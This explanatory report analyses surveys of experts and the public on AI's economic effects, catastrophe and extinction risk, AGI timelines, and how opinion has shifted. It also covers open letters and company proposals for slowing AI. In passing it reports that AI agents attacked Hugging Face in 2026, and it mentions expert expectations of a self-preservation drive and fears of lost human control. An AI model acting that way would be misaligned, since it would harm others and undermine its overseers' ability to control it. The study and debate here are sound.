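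The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the underrepresented groups, which changed the main results little. Weighting could not correct for differences in opinion between economists who will spend a day on such a survey and those who won't.

Taking every scenario into account, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year both up to 2030 and in the late 2040s. Typical official and private forecasts for the period up to 2030 are about 2 percent. If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast for the late 2040s rises to 3.5 percent among economists and 5.3 percent among AI experts, a group that combines the company staff with the policy researchers.

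Economists also expect losses in the rapid scenario. The share of adults who work or are looking for work would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. Experts attribute roughly half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest to causes such as an aging population. The richest tenth of households would hold 80 percent of all wealth.

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent probability, and every group in the study considered it the least likely of the three. A headline about 95-year lifespans or 5 percent growth therefore describes a future that most of these respondents do not expect by 2030. Policymakers may still want to prepare for an outcome with that probability.

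Medians are also easy to misreport, because a median below some figure almost never means that nobody expects more. In the investor newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement concluded from the same study that nobody outside the AI industry expects growth above 4 percent a year, even if progress is rapid. Every group's median is below 4 percent up to 2030, but the public's median for the late 2040s is 4.5 percent. The typical economist also gives a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 percent in that later period.

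### Specialists and the public

Most specialists are hopeful about AI's overall effect. In the LEAP round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how AI would affect particular human abilities. Among experts, 72.7 percent thought it would make people better at solving problems, while 48.6 percent of the public thought so. A smaller majority of experts, 58.3 percent, expected it to make people better at making difficult decisions, and the public split almost evenly between better and worse.

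About two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9 percent of superforecasters.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports answers to a similar question, asked from August to October 2024 of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based experts found through AI conferences. Of the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, almost the same as in LEAP. Of the public, 17 percent agreed, far below LEAP's 42 percent.

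Some of that difference may reflect a change in opinion between 2024 and 2026, but the two public samples also differ. LEAP's public panel consists largely of people who were especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for having too few older people, for example, but not for having too many people who find AI interesting. The gap between specialists and ordinary Americans is therefore probably wider than LEAP's 15 points.

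### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

The same panel answered questions about harm between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. The experts are more hopeful than the public about AI's overall effect, but they also think such an event is much more likely.

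Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a technology that may soon help run transport, power grids and weapons, since a single airliner crash could kill that many people. Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems were the next most common answer.

The median expert gives a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035 and a 25 percent chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these figures by 62 percent gives roughly 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031. These results are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

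The institute asked separately about a global catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent. Panelists on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and societies less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything on this scale could happen.

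The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference between the scenarios as a fivefold increase in risk. That is correct for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a tiny base.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall forecast, which neither scenario provides, as 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, at 10 percent by 2100.

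Harms worse than a plane crash but less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity get fewer headlines. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If progress is rapid, experts also gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040.

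### Two groups with higher estimates

People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent.

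The question did not mention AI, and at least one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10 percent but thought a permanent loss of power fairly likely, though not necessarily bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. The 25 percent figure is therefore not a forecast that AI will kill everyone. It also cannot represent AI specialists in general, because most respondents had already decided that these dangers were worth devoting their careers to, and people who thought the risk negligible had little reason to attend the meeting.

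Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a larger study from September to November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on 272 specialists from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the whole group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds, and 214 people completed them all.

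For each of 24 risks, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 20 points for "catastrophic" meant a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they are, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Without new precautions, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for AI's dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, both estimates fell to 12 percent, but none of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

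These figures are far higher than LEAP's 0.3 percent by 2030, but "catastrophic" covers much smaller events here. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial because some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe.

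Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. That comparison is persuasive for a million deaths but less so for a financial loss spread over the world economy. The published percentages do not separate the two.

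Recruitment probably raised the figures as well. Some participants nominated themselves, and each person rated only the risks they knew about, which may also be the ones that worry them most. The team reports means rather than medians, which may have raised the figures further. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up the 24 percentages or concluding that some catastrophe is almost certain, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

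### The risk figures side by side

All the estimates below are medians except the two from the MIT study.

| Event | By | Who answered | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 62% |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 2050 | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 2% |
| The same | 2100 | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 5% |
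| The same, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 2% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 10% |
| Catastrophe of that size from any cause | 2100 | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 10% |
| Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause not specified | 2100 | 59 safety leaders | February 2026 | 25% |
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from AI's dangerous capabilities | 2030 | MIT study's specialists | September–November 2025 | 21.5% (mean) |
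| The same, from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 2030 | MIT study's specialists | September–November 2025 | 21% (mean) |

The LEAP rows are safe to compare with one another because the same panel answered in the same weeks. The panel's median forecast for 2050 is 62 percent for an event that causes 50 deaths and 2 percent for one that kills a tenth of humanity.

The institute did not ask about sudden extinction caused by AI, but LEAP's 5 percent also implies a limit on its probability. Such an extinction would kill more than a tenth of humanity, so an expert who gives the catastrophe a 5 percent chance cannot consistently give sudden extinction a higher one. LEAP's figure happens to match AI Impacts' 2023 median, but the two surveys asked different groups about different events.

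LEAP's 10 percent for a catastrophe from any cause is harder to compare with the safety leaders' 25 percent, because humanity could lose control of its future without mass death, and it could recover from a disaster that killed one person in ten. The safety leaders are very likely more pessimistic than LEAP's experts, but these two figures don't show by how much.

The MIT estimates have no close match in LEAP, but a rough comparison is possible. LEAP's forecasts imply about a 16 percent chance by 2031 of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. This is lower than the MIT study's estimate for dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's event has the same financial threshold as the MIT study's catastrophe and a far lower threshold for deaths. The MIT study also counted damage to rights and institutions, and it asked about harm over five years instead of a single event, which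 could explain part of the difference. The rest could be because the MIT study surveyed a more worried group of specialists.

### The spread inside each group

Quartiles show the disagreement that a median leaves out. Half of the answers fall between the lower and upper quartiles, with a quarter below and a quarter above.

Even among safety leaders whom organizers chose for their concern about existential risk, estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment range from 5 to 95 percent. A quarter of the leaders put it at about 14 percent or lower, and another quarter put it at 50 percent or higher. Nine of the 59 said 70 percent or more.

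The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' study divide just as sharply on the pace of progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 16.5 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. The middle half gave rapid progress a chance of about 5 to 20 percent, close to the economists' range of 7 to 20 percent. Members of each group differ more from one another than the groups do, so claims about what "economists think" or "AI insiders think" usually leave out the larger disagreement within each group. The study also indicates that experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes has more to do with how highly capable AI would affect the economy than with how soon it will arrive.

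Two other ranges are easy to mistake for quartiles. Saeri and colleagues give a confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent around their mean of 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, which indicates how precisely they estimated that mean. The interval would shrink with more participants, even if they disagreed just as much, and individual answers can lie far outside it.

The other kind of range describes one person's uncertainty. LEAP's experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that agreement happens, the median forecast for it is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The spread of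 years shows how unsure a typical expert is, so the 25 percent is not the share of experts who expect AGI before 2039.

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in forecasts across LEAP's early questions came from experts disagreeing with each other, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who sees only the quartiles of the experts' best guesses will think the future is more predictable than the experts do.

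The middle half of the safety leaders put the year by which AGI is as likely as not between 2031 and 2036. Their median was 2033, 17 years earlier than LEAP's. Their definition required AI to be capable of automating more than 90 percent of all jobs, including manual ones, and several said this had made their dates later. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since the system must be on sale and must outperform very good professionals. Because each definition is stricter in some ways, much of the gap probably comes from who answered. People who expect AGI late in the century have less reason to build a career on preventing its dangers now.

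### Hope and fear in the same person

LEAP's median forecasts for both benefits and dangers are higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. The experts forecast an American life expectancy in 2100 that is ten years longer, and a risk of global catastrophe by that year that is five times as high. The medians alone don't show whether individual experts hold both views, because optimists could be producing the hopeful forecasts and pessimists the frightening ones.

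To find out whether the same people hold both high hopes and serious fears about AI, researchers have to look at each person's answers together. Bao and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,352 scientists and classed 40.9 percent as ambivalent, meaning they had both.

An ambivalent specialist who is asked whether AI's effect will be positive or negative has to weigh the benefits against the harms and report only the result. So the 57.5 percent of LEAP's experts who expect a positive effect on the United States may include people who would still give up a great deal to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Their answer reveals little about whether they want more regulation or less. Someone who expects AI to cut deaths from malaria but also fears it will help attackers shut down hospitals could reasonably want both faster medical research and stricter safety tests.

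### Mathematicians on what AI is doing to mathematics

Most of these surveys are about harms that have not happened yet. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to a practice already under way. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues), declares that AI companies harm the field by treating its famous unsolved problems as a benchmark for their systems. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians are really after.

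The signatories can judge this without knowing how to train a language model, because they know what mathematicians learn from working on a hard problem, much as the Cumbrian farmers knew how their sheep grazed. They also have a stake, since their standing rests on the kind of work that AI companies are now automating. A declaration by 25 prizewinners cannot show how many other mathematicians agree, or whether doctoral students, who have more of their careers ahead of them, see the change as a loss or an opportunity.

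Their objection is hard to place on a scale from AI failing to AI succeeding, because the harm they describe comes from AI succeeding. LEAP's questions about deaths, income and life satisfaction would not measure that harm. Even the question about problem-solving might miss it, since a mathematician could expect AI to help people solve far more problems and still fear that people will understand less of the mathematics.

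## Telling whether opinion has really changed

In the summer of 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. By October 2023, the date had moved up to 2047. AI Impacts ran both surveys but did not set out to ask the same researchers twice, so the change in the forecast does not necessarily mean that researchers changed their minds.

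### New people or the same people

In a repeated survey, such as the one run by AI Impacts, a new group answers the same question each time, while in a matched panel the same people answer at both dates.

These methods can give different results even when both work perfectly. For example, a field might have 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom expect AGI before 2040. Over the next two years nobody changes their mind, but 500 newcomers join, 300 of whom also expect AGI before 2040. The share rises from 30 to 40 percent. A repeated survey would show this rise, while a matched panel of the original researchers would show no change.

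Repeated surveys of fresh samples can also hide changes. If 100 people become more worried about AI and 100 others become less worried, the total stays the same, and only a panel would reveal that 200 people moved. But panel members drop out, and the ones who stay may be unusually interested in the subject. If nobody new joins, a panel also gradually stops resembling the field. A recent fresh sample is therefore better for finding out what AI researchers think today, while a panel is better for finding out whether some event persuaded anyone.

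### Fifty years of forecasts

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues count 19 earlier surveys about when AI will reach human level, the first from 1972. At about that time, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled several dozen computer scientists in Britain and the United States, and most thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known poll of the early 2010s, with 170 replies from four groups, including people who had attended AGI conferences and highly cited AI researchers.

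| When people answered | Survey | What machines had to do | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| May–June 2016 | First AI Impacts survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| September 2019–March 2020 | Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
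| Summer 2022 | Second AI Impacts survey | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | Third AI Impacts survey | Same as 2016 | 2047 |

Either of two differences between the surveys could account for much of the 21-year gap between the first two rows. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions, which is an easier target than every task. People who travel to a conference on AGI also probably expect it sooner than the average author of a machine learning paper. The last column therefore does not establish that specialists lost confidence after 2013 and regained it ten years later.

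A survey's forecast date can shift by a few years because of the calculation alone. AI Impacts' method of averaging everyone's probability curves gives 2061 for the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that describe each curve and got 2058 from the same answers. AI Impacts first reported its 2022 result as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after correcting its code and data.

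### The first matched panel

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. As far as the team knew, nobody had previously compared the same people's forecasts of AI progress over time.

The 49 had become more cautious, moving their combined date for machines outperforming people at every task from 2062 to 2076. But the fresh sample of 2019 gave almost the same date as the whole 2016 group, 2060 compared with 2058.

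With only 49 people, a shift of 14 years could easily be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues report that it is not statistically significant. The fresh samples are larger but hard to compare, because the panel was asked the 2016 question again, while the newcomers were asked the easier one in the table. If opinion had stayed the same, the easier target should have brought an earlier date. It didn't, so researchers in general may have grown a little more cautious too, but the evidence is too weak to settle it.

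The newcomers expected several specific achievements much sooner than researchers had in 2016. The date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues think this may reflect progress in language models based on the transformer, the design behind most of today's models. Researchers had apparently noticed the new technology but did not bring forward the date for everything else.

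### Why the date fell by 13 years

AI Impacts had about four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, so at least about three-quarters of the 2023 respondents must have been new. It had also widened its invitations from two conferences to five conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the original two conferences with the full sample and found very similar opinions wherever they checked, so the wider invitations explain little of the shift. Newcomers at the original conferences could still explain some of it, because AI Impacts did not match individuals across the two surveys.

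New systems are a better explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. The forecasts also moved on both versions of the question, and the date by which researchers gave even odds of machines doing every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. But two famous open letters also appeared in 2023, and several countries made their first serious attempts to regulate AI. The survey can't distinguish researchers who were impressed by GPT-4 from those influenced by other people's reactions to it.

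The 13-year shift in the even-odds date also makes the change in opinion look bigger than it was. The 2022 forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2060. A straight line between those points puts the chance by 2047 at about 33 percent, though this is only approximate because the real forecast was a curve. The 2023 forecast put the chance by 2047 at 50 percent. That rise of about 17 points moved the even-odds date by 13 years because the curve climbs so slowly. The date for a 10 percent chance moved by only two years, to 2027.

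Forecasts for specific tasks moved even less. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both years, including folding laundry and writing a hit song. On average, the date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of doing a task moved one year earlier. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

Researchers did not become more afraid, either. Two questions about human extinction or a similar loss of power appeared in both surveys, and the median answers stayed at 5 and 10 percent. The share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. In early 2024, a journalist could accurately have reported that researchers expected powerful AI sooner than before, but not that the survey showed growing alarm.

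### What 264 people did in nine months

The best evidence of individuals changing their minds comes from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked panelists in the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, how important AI will be by 2040. They answered on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards, a "technology of the decade", at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

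Each panelist divided 100 percent among the levels, and the institute calculated the average level this implied. Someone who gave level 8 a 60 percent chance and level 9 a 40 percent chance would have an average of 8.4.

Altogether 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The average among the public, whom the institute counted separately, rose by only 0.07.

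Over the same nine months of news, 15 percent of the 264 panelists (about 40 people) raised their rating of AI's importance by more than a point, and 11 percent (about 29) lowered it by more than a point. The other 74 percent stayed within one point of their first answer.

The institute's summary gives no margin of error for the average rise, but its percentages allow a rough check on whether the rise was real. It puts 26 percent of the individual changes beyond one point. If the changes follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 0.9. Dividing this by the square root of 264, the size of the whole group, gives an uncertainty of 0.055 in the average change. The average rise for the whole group is between 0.20 and 0.39, at least three and a half times that uncertainty. Even if the spread were 50 percent larger, chance would be unlikely to explain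 the rise. The separate figures for experts and superforecasters are less certain because each group is smaller.

Answers that stay "within one point" can still change meaningfully, since a full point is the difference between electricity and agriculture. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38 to 53 percent. Among superforecasters, "technology of the century" replaced "technology of the decade" as the most popular choice.

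AI itself changed faster than this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the longest software task a model can complete four times out of five, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. When the institute opened its survey on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Panelists may have had good reason to change their answers only a little. Someone who expected rapid progress in 2025, and then saw it, had no reason to answer differently in 2026. AI's importance in 2040 also depends on how companies and governments use it, and nine months of better models provide little evidence about that. Still, many panelists moved in opposite directions, which is a reason to doubt that a dramatic new system would bring specialists into agreement.

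### How to date a survey that nobody has repeated

Most surveys are not repeated, so readers have to judge how out of date the answers are. People still cite a figure from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the 475 people who answered its survey, 76 percent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

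Given the publication date, nobody can have answered after March 2025, so by December 2026 these opinions were at least 20 months old. When they answered, the respondents had not seen any of the models released since then, or the Hugging Face incident.

Readers also need to check whether the words still mean the same thing. In early 2025, "current approaches" could have meant building larger models and training them to predict more text. It could also have included reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced only months earlier and which learn to work through a problem step by step before answering.

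OpenAI has since published a record of how well its models predict text before the later stages of training, a measure called perplexity. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other later stages of training. The score improved sharply again from GPT-5.3 onward. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's method of measurement may have produced this pattern, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

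The first part of this record supports the AAAI's respondents if they meant that bigger text predictors would not be enough, but later events count heavily against them if they meant that the whole approach was close to its limits. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence of how fast the leading companies are advancing. Neither reading settles the original question about AGI. LeCun's remarks in Paris in September 2026 show that at least one prominent specialist still doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but they don't show what the 76 percent think now. An accurate citation would present the figure as an opinion from before March 2025, not as the current view of most AI researchers.

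### People who explained why they changed

Surveys measure how many people moved but rarely why. Individual accounts usually give reasons, and a reader can test those.

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Part of his reason was that thousands of copies of one digital model can each learn something different and share it almost at once, which human brains cannot do. Bengio also revised his estimate that year. ChatGPT had abilities he had expected to take much longer, so he cut the time he expected until human-level AI from decades or even centuries to between 5 and 20 years. Both men became more worried because they now expected powerful AI sooner.

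Amodei wrote in September 2026 that his position had hardened in recent months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought more capable agents that behaved the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

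A report on Anthropic changed more opinions in November. The company had let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that this led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. METR's own team had not expected such an acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz changed his own view little because he already believed that AI was speeding up research. How much a report changes someone's opinion therefore depends on what they already believed, as well as on how strong the evidence is. The published evidence is also incomplete, because Anthropic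 redacted much of METR's analysis, including the part on what might slow progress down.

Some changes go the other way. Mowshowitz has long warned that AI could kill everyone, but in July 2026 he wrote that a public letter by AI company employees had noticeably raised his hopes for a good future. He explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter might lead to action and that it showed more support for such action than he had thought existed, though he had not come to think the technology was safer.

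Stories like these are poor evidence of how opinion in general is changing. The press covers a famous scientist who becomes frightened, but not a colleague who heard the same arguments and kept the same opinion. Someone who becomes less worried may also have little reason to announce it. LEAP's panel, where 11 percent moved sharply down, includes people who would never have given an interview about changing their minds.

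### What people will sign

Public statements leave a dated record, and they are often cited as proof that alarm is spreading.

| Date | Who signed | What the text asks for | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Figures in technology and others | A six-month pause in developing advanced AI | Over 1,100 at first |
| May 2023 | AI scientists and other public figures | Treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Hundreds |
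| October 2025 | The general public and prominent figures | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Over 50,000 |
| July 2026 | Employees of leading AI companies | US support for international tools to control the pace of automated AI development | Over 1,200 |
| October 2026 | Scientists from 34 countries | An international body to oversee containment standards and record incidents | About 400 |

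These statements can't be compared like a series of polls, because the wording and the people who could sign changed each time, and no one knows how many people saw each one and declined. The Center for AI Safety called the October 2025 signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and they included five Nobel laureates. But a public petition can collect 50,000 names without any specialist changing their mind.

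People sign a particular wording, so even one person's choices can be hard to interpret. Hinton dismissed the six-month pause proposed in 2023 but signed the call for a ban in 2025. He may have changed his mind about remedies, or he may have thought that a ban on one kind of system, with conditions for lifting it, was a different proposal from a pause.

The July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the most informative of the five, because its signatories work for the companies it would affect. Fortune (2026) reports that they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this was deliberate, since it let people sign without agreeing that the time had come or saying how serious the danger was.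 The long list of signatories therefore shows wide support for developing ways to slow AI, but does not show how many of them wanted to use those methods.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) recorded 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, about a quarter of the total, in a copy of the list from 28 July. The total kept growing, and the software developer Willison later quoted 1,324, so any count should be dated, just as a survey should. The anonymous signatories may have feared for their jobs or wanted privacy. Either way, a list of names alone would have understated support inside the companies.

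When OpenAI co-founder John Schulman signed the letter, he commented that it helps to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). If many employees already privately agreed, making their agreement visible could look like a sudden change of opinion even if hardly anyone had changed their mind.

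A warning from September 2026 may be a similar case. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic said automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI makes progress far faster. AI Impacts had asked researchers about a similar argument in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and each time the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. The field already knew of the idea before 2026, but leading scientists at the companies were now warning governments about it.

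LeCun, who blames the recent incidents on bad engineering, did not sign the October 2026 letter, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

### What the laboratory leaders proposed in late 2026

The heads of the AI companies changed their public positions considerably between July and December 2026. In July, Altman said that companies "may have to pace" AI development so that society could adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement that no company could risk slowing down alone. By the end of November, OpenAI and Amodei had each published proposals for limits.

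OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The company argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what its makers intend, if it were far beyond their understanding. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, alongside other tests. At the first limit, the main check would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than have people lose control over the future.

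Amodei's proposal, also published on 30 November, focuses on speed. If a new model were much more capable than the last, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for work on safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers limits on capability to caps on computing power, and would let a qualified agency set the limits. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. But he still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Some members of Congress want a permanent ban on superintelligence instead.

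Neither company gave a value for any limit on capability, so readers cannot tell whether their next models would fall below it. Both have commercial reasons to want shared rules. A company that slows down alone loses customers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto reports that some readers saw Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of that sale, while others thought it asked for far too little.

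The companies' sacrifices are harder to dismiss as marketing. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this significantly weakened its competitive position. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of its next model's training from November to January, and Amodei says no incident prompted this. Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for the pause and the delay. Amodei also describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could extend the delay, and whether it does so while rivals release new models will be better evidence of how firmly its leaders hold this view than a third essay would be.

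## Finding out why specialists disagree

LeCun and Bengio have both commented on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, and they still disagree about whether AI agents are dangerous. More news of similar incidents will probably not resolve their disagreement, because each man interprets the attack through his existing beliefs about what AI is and how far people can control it. Other specialists disagree about how capable AI will become or how quickly societies change. Specialists' jobs may also influence all of these beliefs. Researchers have tested each of these explanations, though mostly on small groups.

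A reader who knows why specialists disagree also knows what evidence to watch for. Two specialists who disagree about when AI will run its own research will eventually learn who was right, but no experiment can settle how much danger a faster cure for cancer is worth.

### Values or predictions

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the points where opposing arguments diverge. The latest version, from September 2026, covers statements about AI's risks and effects by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a science and technology interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models broke each guest's argument into premises and labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same subject.

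On existential risk, 40 percent of the underlying disagreements were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts and 11 percent about values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that good systems can counter bad ones much as spam filters counter spam. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a system that keeps changing itself, and that a failure on this scale would leave no second chance.

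Guests who argued about jobs disagreed mainly over forecasts, especially whether new kinds of work will replace old ones, as they have in the past. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether friendship with a machine is real friendship. But there were only 65 optimistic and pessimistic arguments to compare, so this difference could be due to chance. In about three-quarters of the opposing pairs on this subject, the two arguments didn't contradict each other, so one person could have held both views.

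The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of AI specialists, and people may not state their real reasons. Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but language models also sorted the arguments into types. Still, the result suggests that most of the public argument is about what AI will do. People who agreed on that could still disagree about what to do next. Amodei's case against a halt, for example, depends partly on how much he values the cures that a halt would delay.

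### A tool or an agent

In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool were more likely to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. Respondents who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

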